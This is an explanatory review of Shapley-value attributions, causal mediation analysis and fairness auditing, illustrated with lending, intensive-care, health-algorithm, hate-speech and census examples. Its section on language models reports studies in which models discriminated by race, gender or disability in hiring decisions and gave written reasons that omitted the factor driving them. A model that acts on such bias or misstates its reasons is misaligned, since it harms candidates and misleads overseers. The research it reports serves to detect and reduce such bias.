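The credit entering income equals the credit leaving it. The credits show that the model responds only to income and that, if the graph is right, a third of the applicant's shortfall comes from the effect of group on income.

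Wang and colleagues tested the method on a US health survey of 9,932 people, using a model that predicts survival. For one person, age had an attribution of −0.26 under the conditional version, as if being older protected them, but a positive attribution under the marginal and asymmetric versions. Race had an attribution of 0.09 under the conditional version and 0 under the other two. The conditional version had shifted attribution between inputs that were merely correlated.

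Of the methods tested on linear models, only Shapley Flow recovered direct and indirect effects without error. But the researchers calculated the correct answers from the same graph that they gave to Shapley Flow, so the tests show that the method handles a given graph properly but not whether the graph is right. Their survey graph treats race, age and sex as starting points that affect poverty and health. They call it an oversimplification and say the relationship between race and measures such as blood pressure is far more complex.

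### do-Shapley values

The first three methods explain a model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, apply the same idea to outcomes in the world. Their value function is

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where Y can be the real outcome, such as whether a customer renews a subscription. If Y is a model's output, the do-Shapley value is the same as the causal Shapley value.

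The difference matters for the insurer that used hearing loss to predict lung damage because it had no record of foundry work, which causes both. For someone with hearing loss, the causal Shapley value of that input is +0.5, because changing it changes the prediction. The do-Shapley value for actual lung damage is 0, because hearing loss does not damage the lungs.

Martin and Haufe found a similar difference in their simulation of breakfast and diabetes. Causal Shapley values still made a large breakfast look protective, while the do-Shapley value ignores this kind of non-causal association. A chart labelled "causal" can therefore mislead readers about the world if it explains a model's output. The terms are also used inconsistently. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value.

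A do-Shapley value is harder to obtain because analysts can't test interventions in the world as they can test new inputs on a model, so they have to work out from existing records what an intervention would do. Jung and colleagues prove that this is possible if no variable shares a hidden cause with anything it directly affects.

If the insurer's graph has an arrow from hearing loss to lung damage and a hidden cause of both, the insurer cannot tell from the records how much of the association comes from each. Leaving out the arrow makes the calculation possible, but only by assuming that hearing loss has no effect on lung damage. The insurer needs work histories, or medical knowledge about hearing and lungs, before the method can help. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) makes the calculation more practical, but also assumes that the analyst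 knows the graph and that the effect can be estimated from the data.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Analysts who want to know why two groups have different outcomes often divide the gap into direct and indirect effects without using Shapley values. Let Y(a, m) be a person's outcome if their group were a and their mediator, such as income, were m. Let M(a) be the income they would have if their group were a. The natural direct and indirect effects are

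NDE = E[ Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

NIE = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) ]

The direct effect is the effect of changing the group from 0 to 1 while income stays as it would have been in group 0. The indirect effect is the effect of keeping the group at 1 and changing income from what it would have been in group 0 to what it would have been in group 1. They add up to the total effect. Here I leave aside the dispute about whether changing someone's race is meaningful.

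Suppose another lender rejects 10 percent of high-income applicants and 30 percent of low-income applicants from group 0, and 15 percent and 35 percent from group 1. As before, 80 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1 have high incomes, and group affects income. The direct effect of group on rejection is 5 percentage points. The indirect effect through income is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so the total effect is 13 points.

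If the lender adds the 5 points only for low-income members of group 1, the split depends on which group's incomes the analyst uses to calculate the direct effect. The total effect is then 11 points. With the incomes of group 0, where 20 percent are low, the direct effect is 1 point and the indirect effect is 10. With the incomes of group 1, the direct effect is 3 points and the indirect effect is 8. Both splits are correct, so the analyst has to state which incomes they used.

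Nobody observes Y(1, M(0)), because it combines one group with the income the same person would have had in the other. To estimate it from records, analysts usually assume that, after they adjust for the background variables they have measured:

- no hidden cause affects both group and outcome
- no hidden cause affects both group and income
- no hidden cause affects both income and outcome
- no common cause of income and outcome is itself an effect of group

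Each group must also include people at the relevant income levels. The last assumption in the list is especially hard to defend for race. If racial segregation determines which school people attend, and schooling affects both their income and their chance of getting a loan, the assumption fails even if the analyst has perfect school records.

Software can split a disparity into precise-looking parts without checking the assumptions behind the split. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analysed a standard census dataset in which women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. It assumed a causal graph and attributed about 16 of those points to a direct effect of gender. That direct effect could include employers paying women less, or time out of work to care for children that the dataset doesn't record. Someone who already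 thinks women are less capable could read the 16 points as support for that view.

When the assumptions are too strong, researchers can report a range instead of a single number. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for the effects of race on scores that predict reoffending.

### Deaths in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more careful examples of such a decomposition. It compares deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care in two datasets. One covered 1,035,890 patients in 181 Australian hospitals from 2018 to 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The other covered 38,844 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, of whom 4,640 were African American.

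Their graph puts the variables in four groups: race or ethnicity, confounders, mediators and death. The confounders are age and sex and, in Australia, a measure of socioeconomic status based on postcode. The mediators include the reason for admission and the severity of illness. These are the differences in death rates, in percentage points, where a positive number means more deaths among minority patients:

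| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Through confounders | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect effect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Overall difference | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The overall differences have opposite signs in the two countries, but each component has the same sign in both. Minority patients were on average 13.6 years younger in Australia and 6.3 years younger in Boston, which lowered their risk. They also had worse chronic health and more often arrived as urgent cases, which raised it.

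Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those from the minority were less likely to die. This direct effect is the easiest to misread, because a reader might conclude that minority patients are biologically tougher. Plečko and colleagues judged a biological explanation unlikely because the pattern appeared in medical admissions but not in surgical ones, and in two populations with very different ancestry.

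They think it more likely that poor access to primary care sends minority patients to intensive care with conditions that a doctor could have treated earlier. If these extra patients are less ill than their records suggest, they bring down the group's death rate. Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14 percent less likely to enter after planned surgery. The apparent protection also tended to be larger for the ages and types of admission where Indigenous people were most over-represented (a correlation of 0.45). This is only moderate support, because the comparison has 12 combinations of age and admission type, and differences in disease rates could also contribute.

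On this account, the "direct effect" largely reflects who gets into intensive care, much like the effect of the admission rules in the earlier example of a hospital with two groups of patients. The advantage also doesn't seem to last. *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people admitted to intensive care* followed 330,712 Australian patients and found that, after adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity and other factors, Indigenous patients had a 20 percent higher risk of death over a year.

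The graph is also open to question. Plečko and colleagues treat age as a confounder, but suggest that minority patients arrive younger because of chronic illness or poor access to care. If being Indigenous affects the age at which people become ill enough for intensive care, age is partly a mediator, and some of the −1.8 points belongs in the indirect effect. Socioeconomic status raises the same problem if discrimination has made Indigenous people poorer.

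Narrower causal questions can be easier to answer. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, can have different errors for Black and white patients. *Path-Specific Effects for Pulse-Oximetry Guided Decisions in Critical Care* estimated how much these errors affect whether doctors put patients on a ventilator. Contrary to earlier work, it found little effect. The study still depends on a causal graph, but it covers only the errors of one device, not everything that race might affect.

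### The mortgage study

*Decomposing Discrimination*, Duraimurugan Rajamanickam's working paper with the large gap between SHAP and causal estimates, is less well supported. It uses 89,465 home loan applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders rejected 17.0 percent of Black applicants and 9.5 percent of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Rajamanickam estimates a total effect of 7.9 points, made up of a direct effect of 1.9 and an indirect effect of 6.1 (the parts sum to slightly more because of rounding).

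These are interventional effects, a variation on natural effects. The calculation uses a random draw from the finances of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods, instead of the finances that an applicant would have had as a member of the other group. This avoids some of the assumptions behind natural effects. But analysts still need to measure the common causes of people's finances and the lender's decision. Rajamanickam claims to do without measuring them, and the paper's graph explicitly allows for hidden common causes, such as inherited wealth.

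The proof depends on this chain, where Y is rejection, A is race, M is the applicant's finances and W is information about the neighbourhood:

E[ Y(a, m) | W ] = E[ Y(a, m) | A = a, W ] = E[ Y | A = a, M = m, W ]

The first step follows from the paper's assumptions, but the second does not. The middle term is what the rejection rate would be if everyone in group a had finances m. The last term is the rejection rate among members of the group who actually have finances m, and they may differ from the rest of the group in ways the lender can see but that are missing from the data.

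A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 400 white and 400 Black people apply for a loan, and 200 in each group have insecure jobs. The lender phones employers, rejects everyone with an insecure job and accepts everyone else, without considering race or debt. Among white applicants, the 200 with insecure jobs have high debts and the rest do not. Among Black applicants, the 200 with insecure jobs have high debts, and so do 100 of those with secure jobs.

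Race and debt have no effect on the lender's decisions, so the true direct and indirect effects are both zero. But the data record debts and not job security. Among people with high debts, the lender rejects all the white applicants and two thirds of the Black ones. The paper's formula compares the groups at the white applicants' level of debt, half high and half low:

Direct effect = ½ × (67% − 100%) + ½ × (0% − 0%) ≈ −17 points

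Indirect effect = 67% × (75% − 50%) ≈ +17 points

The formula indicates favouritism towards Black applicants and an equally large effect of debt, but neither exists. If insecure jobs were associated with low debt instead, the same kind of error could make the formula indicate 17 points of discrimination where there is none.

Rajamanickam also calls the 1.9 points a lower bound on direct discrimination. The argument relies on Jensen's inequality, which requires a curve that bends in one direction, but the paper assumes only that worse finances never reduce the chance of rejection. That assumption is not enough to establish the bound. The estimate, from a sample of 30,000 applications, is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.6 points.

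The credit scores are another problem, because the public mortgage files do not contain them. Rajamanickam estimated them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lender's stated reasons for rejected ones. The "credit score" therefore depends partly on the decision it is meant to explain. If a loan officer rejected a Black applicant out of prejudice and wrote "credit history" on the form, the method could give that applicant a low score and count the discrimination as an indirect effect. The paper treats the errors in these scores as random noise, even though they depend on the lender's decision.

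The split into 1.9 and 6.1 points is therefore not an established causal effect, and comparing it with the 0.8 points that SHAP attributed to race does not show how far off SHAP was. A mediator can still absorb the weight on race, as unemployment did when the bank added it to its model.

### Disputing an arrow

In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering the main questions in explainable AI. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the result is not very surprising. The proof also assumes no unmeasured confounders. Karimi accepts that the true model is hard to obtain. For social categories, people may not even agree on what evidence would show which model is true.

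*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2025) connects these disagreements to politics. People who blame unjust institutions for group differences tend to think the data reflect that injustice, while those who blame individual choices are more likely to consider the data unbiased. Lam proposes drawing a separate graph for each set of beliefs so people can see which assumptions lead to which policies.

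A graph can make a belief about a category easier to challenge, but it does not prove the belief and can leave its most contentious part unstated. In the lender's graph, the arrow from group to income could mean that employers reject members of the group or that members work less hard. The causal Shapley value is −0.05 either way, so a prejudiced reader could accept the graph and the number without changing their mind.

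A more detailed graph would separate these explanations. It might have one arrow from group to employers' perceptions, another from those perceptions to hiring, and a third from hiring to income. Researchers can then look for evidence about each arrow. The résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago supports the second arrow, but it doesn't show how much of the income gap among this lender's applicants comes from hiring.

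## Attributions as evidence that a model discriminates

An auditor can test whether a lender's model uses race by changing the entry for race, running the model again and seeing whether the score changes. The auditor does not need to know why incomes differ between groups. Marginal Shapley values come close to running this test for many combinations of entries, so the case for feature attributions is strongest when they are used to audit a model.

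In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe a chart for "Mr. Z", whom a classifier marked as likely to be arrested. The bar for race is the tallest, and they conclude that the classifier is discriminating based on race. If the attribution method is accurate for this classifier, the chart shows that Mr. Z's recorded race affected his prediction. The chart is not evidence about whether people of his race commit more crime.

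Murdoch and colleagues are more critical of a similar number from the Harvard admissions lawsuit. The university's research office fitted a logistic regression to admissions data and found a coefficient of −0.418 for applicants who were Asian and not from low-income families. With the other inputs equal, this means their odds of admission were about a third lower. When an expert for Harvard added more variables, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The plaintiffs' expert also examined the university's "personal ratings", which seemed to hurt Asian applicants. Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed because such regressions establish association at best.

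The classifier itself made the prediction about Mr. Z, so an auditor can test it directly. At Harvard, people made the decisions, and the regression only approximated them. Its coefficient for race depends on which inputs the analyst chose. Adding a biased personal rating could hide discrimination, much as adding unemployment did in the bank's model.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends attributions against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that explanations of opaque models do not let researchers check whether the models' decisions are morally acceptable. Peters replies that LIME or SHAP can show how much race or gender influenced a decision, so developers can judge whether that influence was undue. Peters wants them to compare several methods, hide the inputs these methods highlight to see whether performance falls, and repeat the analysis on different subsets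 of the data. Some uncertainty will remain, but human experts' minds are opaque too, and people still trust their conclusions.

These checks can make an auditor more confident that a chart describes the model correctly, but they don't determine when an influence is "undue". Marginal SHAP, LIME and permutation importance also all give zero to an input the model doesn't use, so their agreement on zero is no evidence that the model lacks proxies for that input.

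### An algorithm that did not use race

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these algorithms.

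The algorithm calculated risk scores from the previous year's insurance claims, and race was not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

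The cause was the developers' decision to have the algorithm predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that Black patients' costs have historically been lower because racism impeded their access to treatment, not because they were healthier. In the hospital's data, Black patients had on average 58 percent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

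To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A marginal SHAP chart would have had no bar for race. Even if its bars had perfectly described how the algorithm estimated costs, they would not have shown that cost was a poor measure of need. Checking the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed this either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that they were equally accurate for Black and white patients.

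Conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to an input the model ignores, might also have missed this problem. Black patients' average score was slightly higher than white patients', at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. A conditional value for race could therefore have been positive for Black patients, which would look like a small advantage in getting help. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with data on patients' health.

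Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, argue that an audit must be able to examine a variable the model does not use, because lenders and others can discriminate through proxies. Their method, cohort Shapley, can do this, and they applied it to race in the COMPAS scores. It can also explain prediction errors. For the health-care algorithm, an auditor could use it to explain the difference between how ill patients were and how ill their scores implied they were. That would be a better test for bias than explaining the scores alone, but it requires a separate measure of health. The developers could also use such a measure to change what the algorithm predicts. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that predicting medical need more directly can improve both accuracy and equity.

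### An input that corrects a measurement

A model can also use race or another social category to avoid disadvantaging a group. Suppose a hospital examines all its patients thoroughly and gives each a severity score. It then trains a model to estimate severity from the number of doctor's visits in the past year, V. Patients in group B make one visit per point of severity. Patients in group A live far from a clinic and make two fewer visits than equally ill patients in group B. The correct model is

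severity = V + 2A

where A is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The groups are the same size, and the average severity in each is 8.

Take one patient from each group with a severity of 8. The patient from group A made 6 visits and the one from group B made 8, while the average across both groups is 7. These are their marginal Shapley values:

| | Visits | Group | Predicted severity |
|---|---|---|---|
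| Patient from group A | −1 | +1 | 8 |
| Patient from group B | +1 | −1 | 8 |

Group has a non-zero attribution for every patient, yet equally ill patients get equal scores. If the hospital deletes the group column and refits the model, the attribution for group becomes zero for every patient, but the predictions get worse. If severity has a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the best linear model without the group column predicts 7.2 for the patient from group A and 8.8 for the patient from group B.

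Defenders of the race term in the old kidney equations made a similar argument, because in the studies used to develop those equations, the same creatinine level corresponded to different average kidney function across racial groups. The value of such a correction depends on the strength of the evidence for it, and it may be inaccurate for some people in the group.

Using the same column can also cause harm. Suppose another hospital predicts costs, and care costs $2,500 per condition in group A and $3,000 in group B because patients in group A have trouble getting treatment. If the hospital bases its predictions on both group and number of conditions, a patient from group A with six conditions gets the same predicted cost as a patient from group B with five. The attribution for group is again non-zero, but here using group lowers the scores of people who need more help.

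If a rule bans any use of race, a reliable non-zero attribution for race would be strong evidence that both hospitals broke it. The attribution alone is not enough to determine whether a hospital treats equally ill people equally.

### Detecting hate speech

With text, researchers can replace a single word and see how a model responds. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether attributions reveal bias in hate speech detection. The researchers trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task and prompted two larger ones, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The models classified online comments from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets that referred to a race, gender or religion without using slurs.

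To measure the unfairness of a prediction, the researchers replaced the words for one group with words for another, for example changing "Muslim" to "Christian" or "Jewish". They then calculated

unfairness(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |

where x is the original comment, x′ is a version about another group, and f is the probability of the label the model first chose. They also computed attributions for the group words with 14 variants of common explanation methods, and checked whether larger attributions went with greater unfairness.

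For the best variants of the attribution methods, predictions with larger attributions tended to be more unfair. One of these variants was occlusion, which removes a word and measures the change in the output. Several others used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation. When the researchers flagged the half of Qwen3's predictions with the largest attributions under one gradient method, average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points for the flagged predictions and 0.09 for the rest.

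This is good evidence that attributions can find predictions that depend on a group word. However, the test favored these methods, because the measure of unfairness also depends on changing that word. The measure would not detect a model that marks comments as hateful because of the writer's dialect.

Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. Wang and colleagues compared the original models with versions they had tried to make less biased, using seven versions of each small model and four of each larger one. They ranked the versions by average attributions for group words, then checked the ranking against unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping group words in a separate sample and measuring unfairness directly. They suspect that efforts to reduce bias also change how a model's attributions behave, which makes comparisons between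 models less reliable than comparisons within one.

Attributions were more useful in training, where the researchers minimised

L = L_task + αL_debias

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large attributions for group words, and α sets the balance between them. Adding the second term reduced several kinds of bias, often with little loss of accuracy. The most consistent improvement was that the rates at which the models missed hate speech became more similar across groups.

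A model can depend less on a group word and still become less fair in other ways. In the study, training BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped, a standard technique that does not use attributions, lowered average unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50. But it raised the disparity between groups in false positives, which are harmless comments marked as hateful, from 0.50 to 5.88.

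### Splitting a fairness gap

Instead of explaining one person's score, Shapley values can divide a gap between groups among a model's inputs. Begley and colleagues proposed explaining unfairness with Shapley values in 2020. For a gap between men and women, the value function could be

v(S) = TPR_men(S) − TPR_women(S)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with an outcome whom the model correctly identifies when given only the inputs in S.

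Suppose the gap is 10 points when a model uses only working hours, 4 when it uses only marital status, 8 when it uses both and 0 when it uses neither. The Shapley values are then

- Hours: ½(10 − 0) + ½(8 − 4) = 7
- Marital status: ½(4 − 0) + ½(8 − 10) = 1

The Shapley values add up to the full gap of 8 points. Marital status has a value of one point, but removing it from the model would widen the gap to 10. A Shapley value averages over models with different sets of inputs, so it does not show what removing an input from the full model would do.

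Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, applied a version of this method to US census data on 48,842 people. Their model used age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among people who did earn that much, it correctly identified men more often than women, by about 24 percentage points. They report this gap as 0.482 because they divided true positive rates by 0.5, the rate they expected from random guessing.

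They also divided it using other rules from game theory. The equal surplus rule credits each input with its effect on its own, then splits the remainder equally among the inputs. The solidarity rule shares contributions more evenly, and in this case it also halves the total.

| | Shapley | Equal surplus | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 | 0.131 |
| Education | 0.067 | −0.152 | 0.042 |
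| Working hours | 0.281 | 0.218 | 0.087 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 | −0.019 |
| Total | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.241 |

Age is the largest contributor under all three rules, but the size of its contribution varies greatly, and education's contribution changes sign. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues handle such disagreements by using a vote across five rules to decide whether an input contributes to unfairness. Voting makes the conclusion less dependent on any one rule, but it doesn't determine how much of the gap is due to age.

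The split also doesn't explain why an input matters. Age could widen the gap if the high-earning women in the data were younger than the high-earning men, and the model predicted lower earnings for younger people. That age difference might reflect past barriers to women's careers, or something about who took part in the census. A reader who sees only "age: 0.430" can't distinguish these explanations and might wrongly conclude that the gap has little to do with gender, since gender has no row of its own.

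Contributions can also cancel out, so a total of zero does not mean that each input affects both groups equally. Adjusting the predictions to make error rates more equal reduced the gap to 0.047, which was not statistically significant. But it also reduced the share of all high earners whom the model identified from about 81 to 68 percent.

Before splitting a gap, an auditor has to choose which gap matters. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica objected that Black defendants had more false positives, while its critics compared how reliable the predictions were for each group. Mase and colleagues quote a formula that shows why the two standards conflict:

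FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program marks as high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it marks as low-risk. PPV is the share of people marked as high-risk who reoffend, and p is the share of all people who reoffend.

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in each of two groups. If half of one group and 40 percent of the other reoffend, their false positive rates are 40 percent and about 27 percent. A Shapley split could be used to explain the gap in false positive rates, but there would be no gap in positive predictive value to explain. The split could not show which of these measures the auditor should care about.

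### Equal outcomes and unequal explanations

Attributions can reveal differences that a comparison of outcomes would miss. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group and who both get a loan. The model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and counts income more in the other's favour. Ferrara describes a similar case, in which a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel out in the approval rates.

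Ferrara's audit tests whether a second model can guess people's group from their attributions better than chance, and if it can, the audit treats this as proof of unequal treatment. The income-scoring lender would fail, because guessing A = 1 for everyone with a low-income attribution and A = 0 for everyone else would be right for 70 percent of applicants. Yet the lender applies the same formula to everyone. Ferrara counts indirect dependence on group as unequal treatment too, but many people would call this an unequal effect of equal treatment.

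Another of Ferrara's tests checks whether a model ranks people with the same task-relevant features differently depending on their group. The lender would pass this test if the auditor accepts income as relevant. The two tests use different standards, and someone has to decide which applies to lending.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because certification requires causal assumptions. This objection is stronger against using attributions to certify fairness than against using them to find problems. Developers can also deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look fair.

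Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) and grouped their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. They found that these claims were often vague, made without an ethical basis or too ambitious for the methods. They recommend specifying which method is used, which kind of fairness it should promote, how it would do so and who would benefit.

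### What language models leave out of their reasons

The reasons a language model gives in words may not identify its biased predictions, even though they seem easier to interpret than a chart. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 whether its own hate speech predictions relied on bias or stereotypes, it flagged only 86 of 4,000. Changing the group words affected the flagged predictions less than the rest, with an average unfairness of 0.065 points compared with 2.59.

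Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a similar problem in hiring. They adapted the résumé experiment by giving language models real résumés under different names and asking whether to interview the candidate. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the names made almost no difference.

The researchers then added details that a real recruiter might include, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates, for example, grew from 2 points to 11. The researchers suspected that language about diversity in Meta's company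 description might be responsible, but the bias remained after they removed that language.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations of their decisions for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the signal of race or gender reversed the decision, but the model's written reasoning mentioned neither and gave only neutral-sounding justifications.

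When the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college can signal prestige or region as well as race.

To test whether race was responsible, they edited the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They first found the average difference between activations for Black and white candidates in separate invented scenarios. When a model assessed a résumé, they moved its activations along the direction of that difference to the midpoint between the two groups, and did the same for gender. This reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias linked to college affiliations, which suggests the models had treated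 them as signals of race. The edit slightly lowered some models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

These results describe the language models, not the candidates or human employers. In the original experiment, employers favoured white-sounding names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 29 models, which favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Alignment, the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring and those of race and gender towards higher odds. An audit that changed only names would have missed the penalty for disability. As Kusner and Loftus point out, few aspects of a complex category are as easy to test as a name, so experiments of this kind can underestimate discrimination.

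## Safeguards for choosing, interpreting and reporting

A team without a trustworthy causal graph still decides what its study is for, which social categories to include, whether to keep them in the model and how to describe the result. These decisions affect how people read the team's attribution chart. Researchers have proposed safeguards for all of these decisions but have tested few of the safeguards on real readers.

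### Deciding what the study is for

The statistician Galit Shmueli distinguishes three aims for a statistical model. Description summarises patterns in data, prediction estimates outcomes for new cases, and explanation identifies causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that SHAP and similar methods are descriptive, despite the name "explainable AI". A predictive model learns associations from its training data, so describing how the model works also describes those data. This is also true of a regression simple enough to read directly.

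They demonstrate the problem with simulated patients whose risk of kidney disease follows known rules:

- Smoking raises blood pressure, which causes kidney disease.
- Older age causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital.
- Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on kidney disease.

The researchers fitted XGBoost to data from 20,000 hospital patients to predict kidney disease, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin as inputs but not diabetes. The model predicted well, assigning the higher risk to the patient with kidney disease in about 80 percent of pairs where only one patient had it. Yet insulin had the strongest association with predicted risk, smoking ranked as the least important input, and older age appeared to lower the risk.

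A doctor who took this chart as advice might stop prescribing insulin, which would harm patients without preventing kidney disease. But a doctor who rejected the model because age had the "wrong" sign would also be mistaken. Among these hospital patients, younger people were more likely to have kidney disease, so the pattern is useful in a model for hospitals. Carriero and colleagues conclude that comparing explanations with medical knowledge is a poor way to judge a model. Agreement between a chart and a reader's existing beliefs about a social group is equally weak evidence that a model is sound.

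Stating the aim takes one sentence and makes it easier to notice conclusions that go beyond that aim. A bank that only wants to forecast defaults can report the accuracy of its forecasts without ranking race among the "drivers" of default. If it wants to explain defaults, it will usually need to study one cause at a time to avoid the Table 2 fallacy. The simulation shows why the distinction between forecasting and explaining matters, but it does not show whether stating the aim changes how people read a chart.

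### Saying what a category stands for

If a team doesn't say what "race" represents in its model, readers will decide for themselves and may assume it means biology. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists questions for teams to ask at each stage of building a health model. One of the earliest is what race represents. The paper advises including race only when it can make the model fairer and the team clearly understands the role race plays in the data.

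They also want teams to ask whether measured circumstances, such as income, wealth, education, language and location, could supplement or replace race. They cite a study in which adding such information improved predictions of which Black patients would die in hospital. The bank could collect data on family wealth, for example, instead of using race as a proxy for it.

Another suggestion is to look at variation within a racial group. If Black borrowers with little family wealth default more often than wealthier Black borrowers, a difference in race cannot explain the gap. This doesn't prove that wealth is the cause, but it reveals differences that comparing group averages would hide.

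The team also needs to document the column itself. Were and colleagues report that US administrative databases are more likely to contain errors about race for patients who are not white. The categories also change. The US government, for example, recently added "Middle Eastern or North African". The authors recommend a "nutrition label" for each dataset that describes its contents, gaps and oddities, along with a record of where the data came from. In 2023, *Nature* updated its advice to authors on reporting race and ethnicity.

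Better measurements cost money and may intrude on privacy, and institutions that serve disadvantaged groups often have the least to spend. New variables can also add noise, and they can hide discrimination, as unemployment did in the earlier bank example. Were and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing on real cases.

### Leaving room for better categories

A team can also settle on its categories too early. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, object to requiring machine learning in public health to follow the rules of formal causal inference. Under those rules, researchers define their variables, draw a causal graph and then test it. This fixes the categories before anyone has looked for associations, whereas scientists often develop categories and associations together. For example, classifying whales as mammals rather than fish lets biologists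 predict more about them.

Broadbent and Grote use obesity as one example from public health. Obesity may be several conditions with different causes, but a graph with one node for "obesity" represents it as a single condition. Obesity and avoiding exercise may also cause each other, which a standard graph does not allow. A model that searches for patterns without these restrictions might suggest a more useful classification.

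The same could happen with disability. Suppose a bank searches its records and finds that defaults cluster among borrowers whose benefits stopped during a reassessment, whatever their diagnosis. "Interrupted benefits" may be a better category than "disabled" for understanding these defaults, but a team that started with a graph containing only a disability node would have missed it.

Broadbent and Grote make a reasonable case for allowing this kind of search, but they recommend caution. They report finding no existing application to a classic public health problem, so the benefits remain speculative. They also think a model might identify an effective intervention before anyone can explain why it works. This is riskier for social categories, because people may treat a newly discovered group as a race or blame its members for the pattern. A team can search freely and still investigate causes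 before it recommends a policy.

### Keeping or dropping the variable

Some researchers want to remove race from medical models altogether. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reviews the case for removal, including critics' argument that race corrections generally lack a robust scientific basis. The kidney equations are the best-known example of such a correction. Were and colleagues also describe a calculator that predicted whether a woman could safely attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean. It estimated lower chances of success for Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged attempts and made further caesareans more likely.

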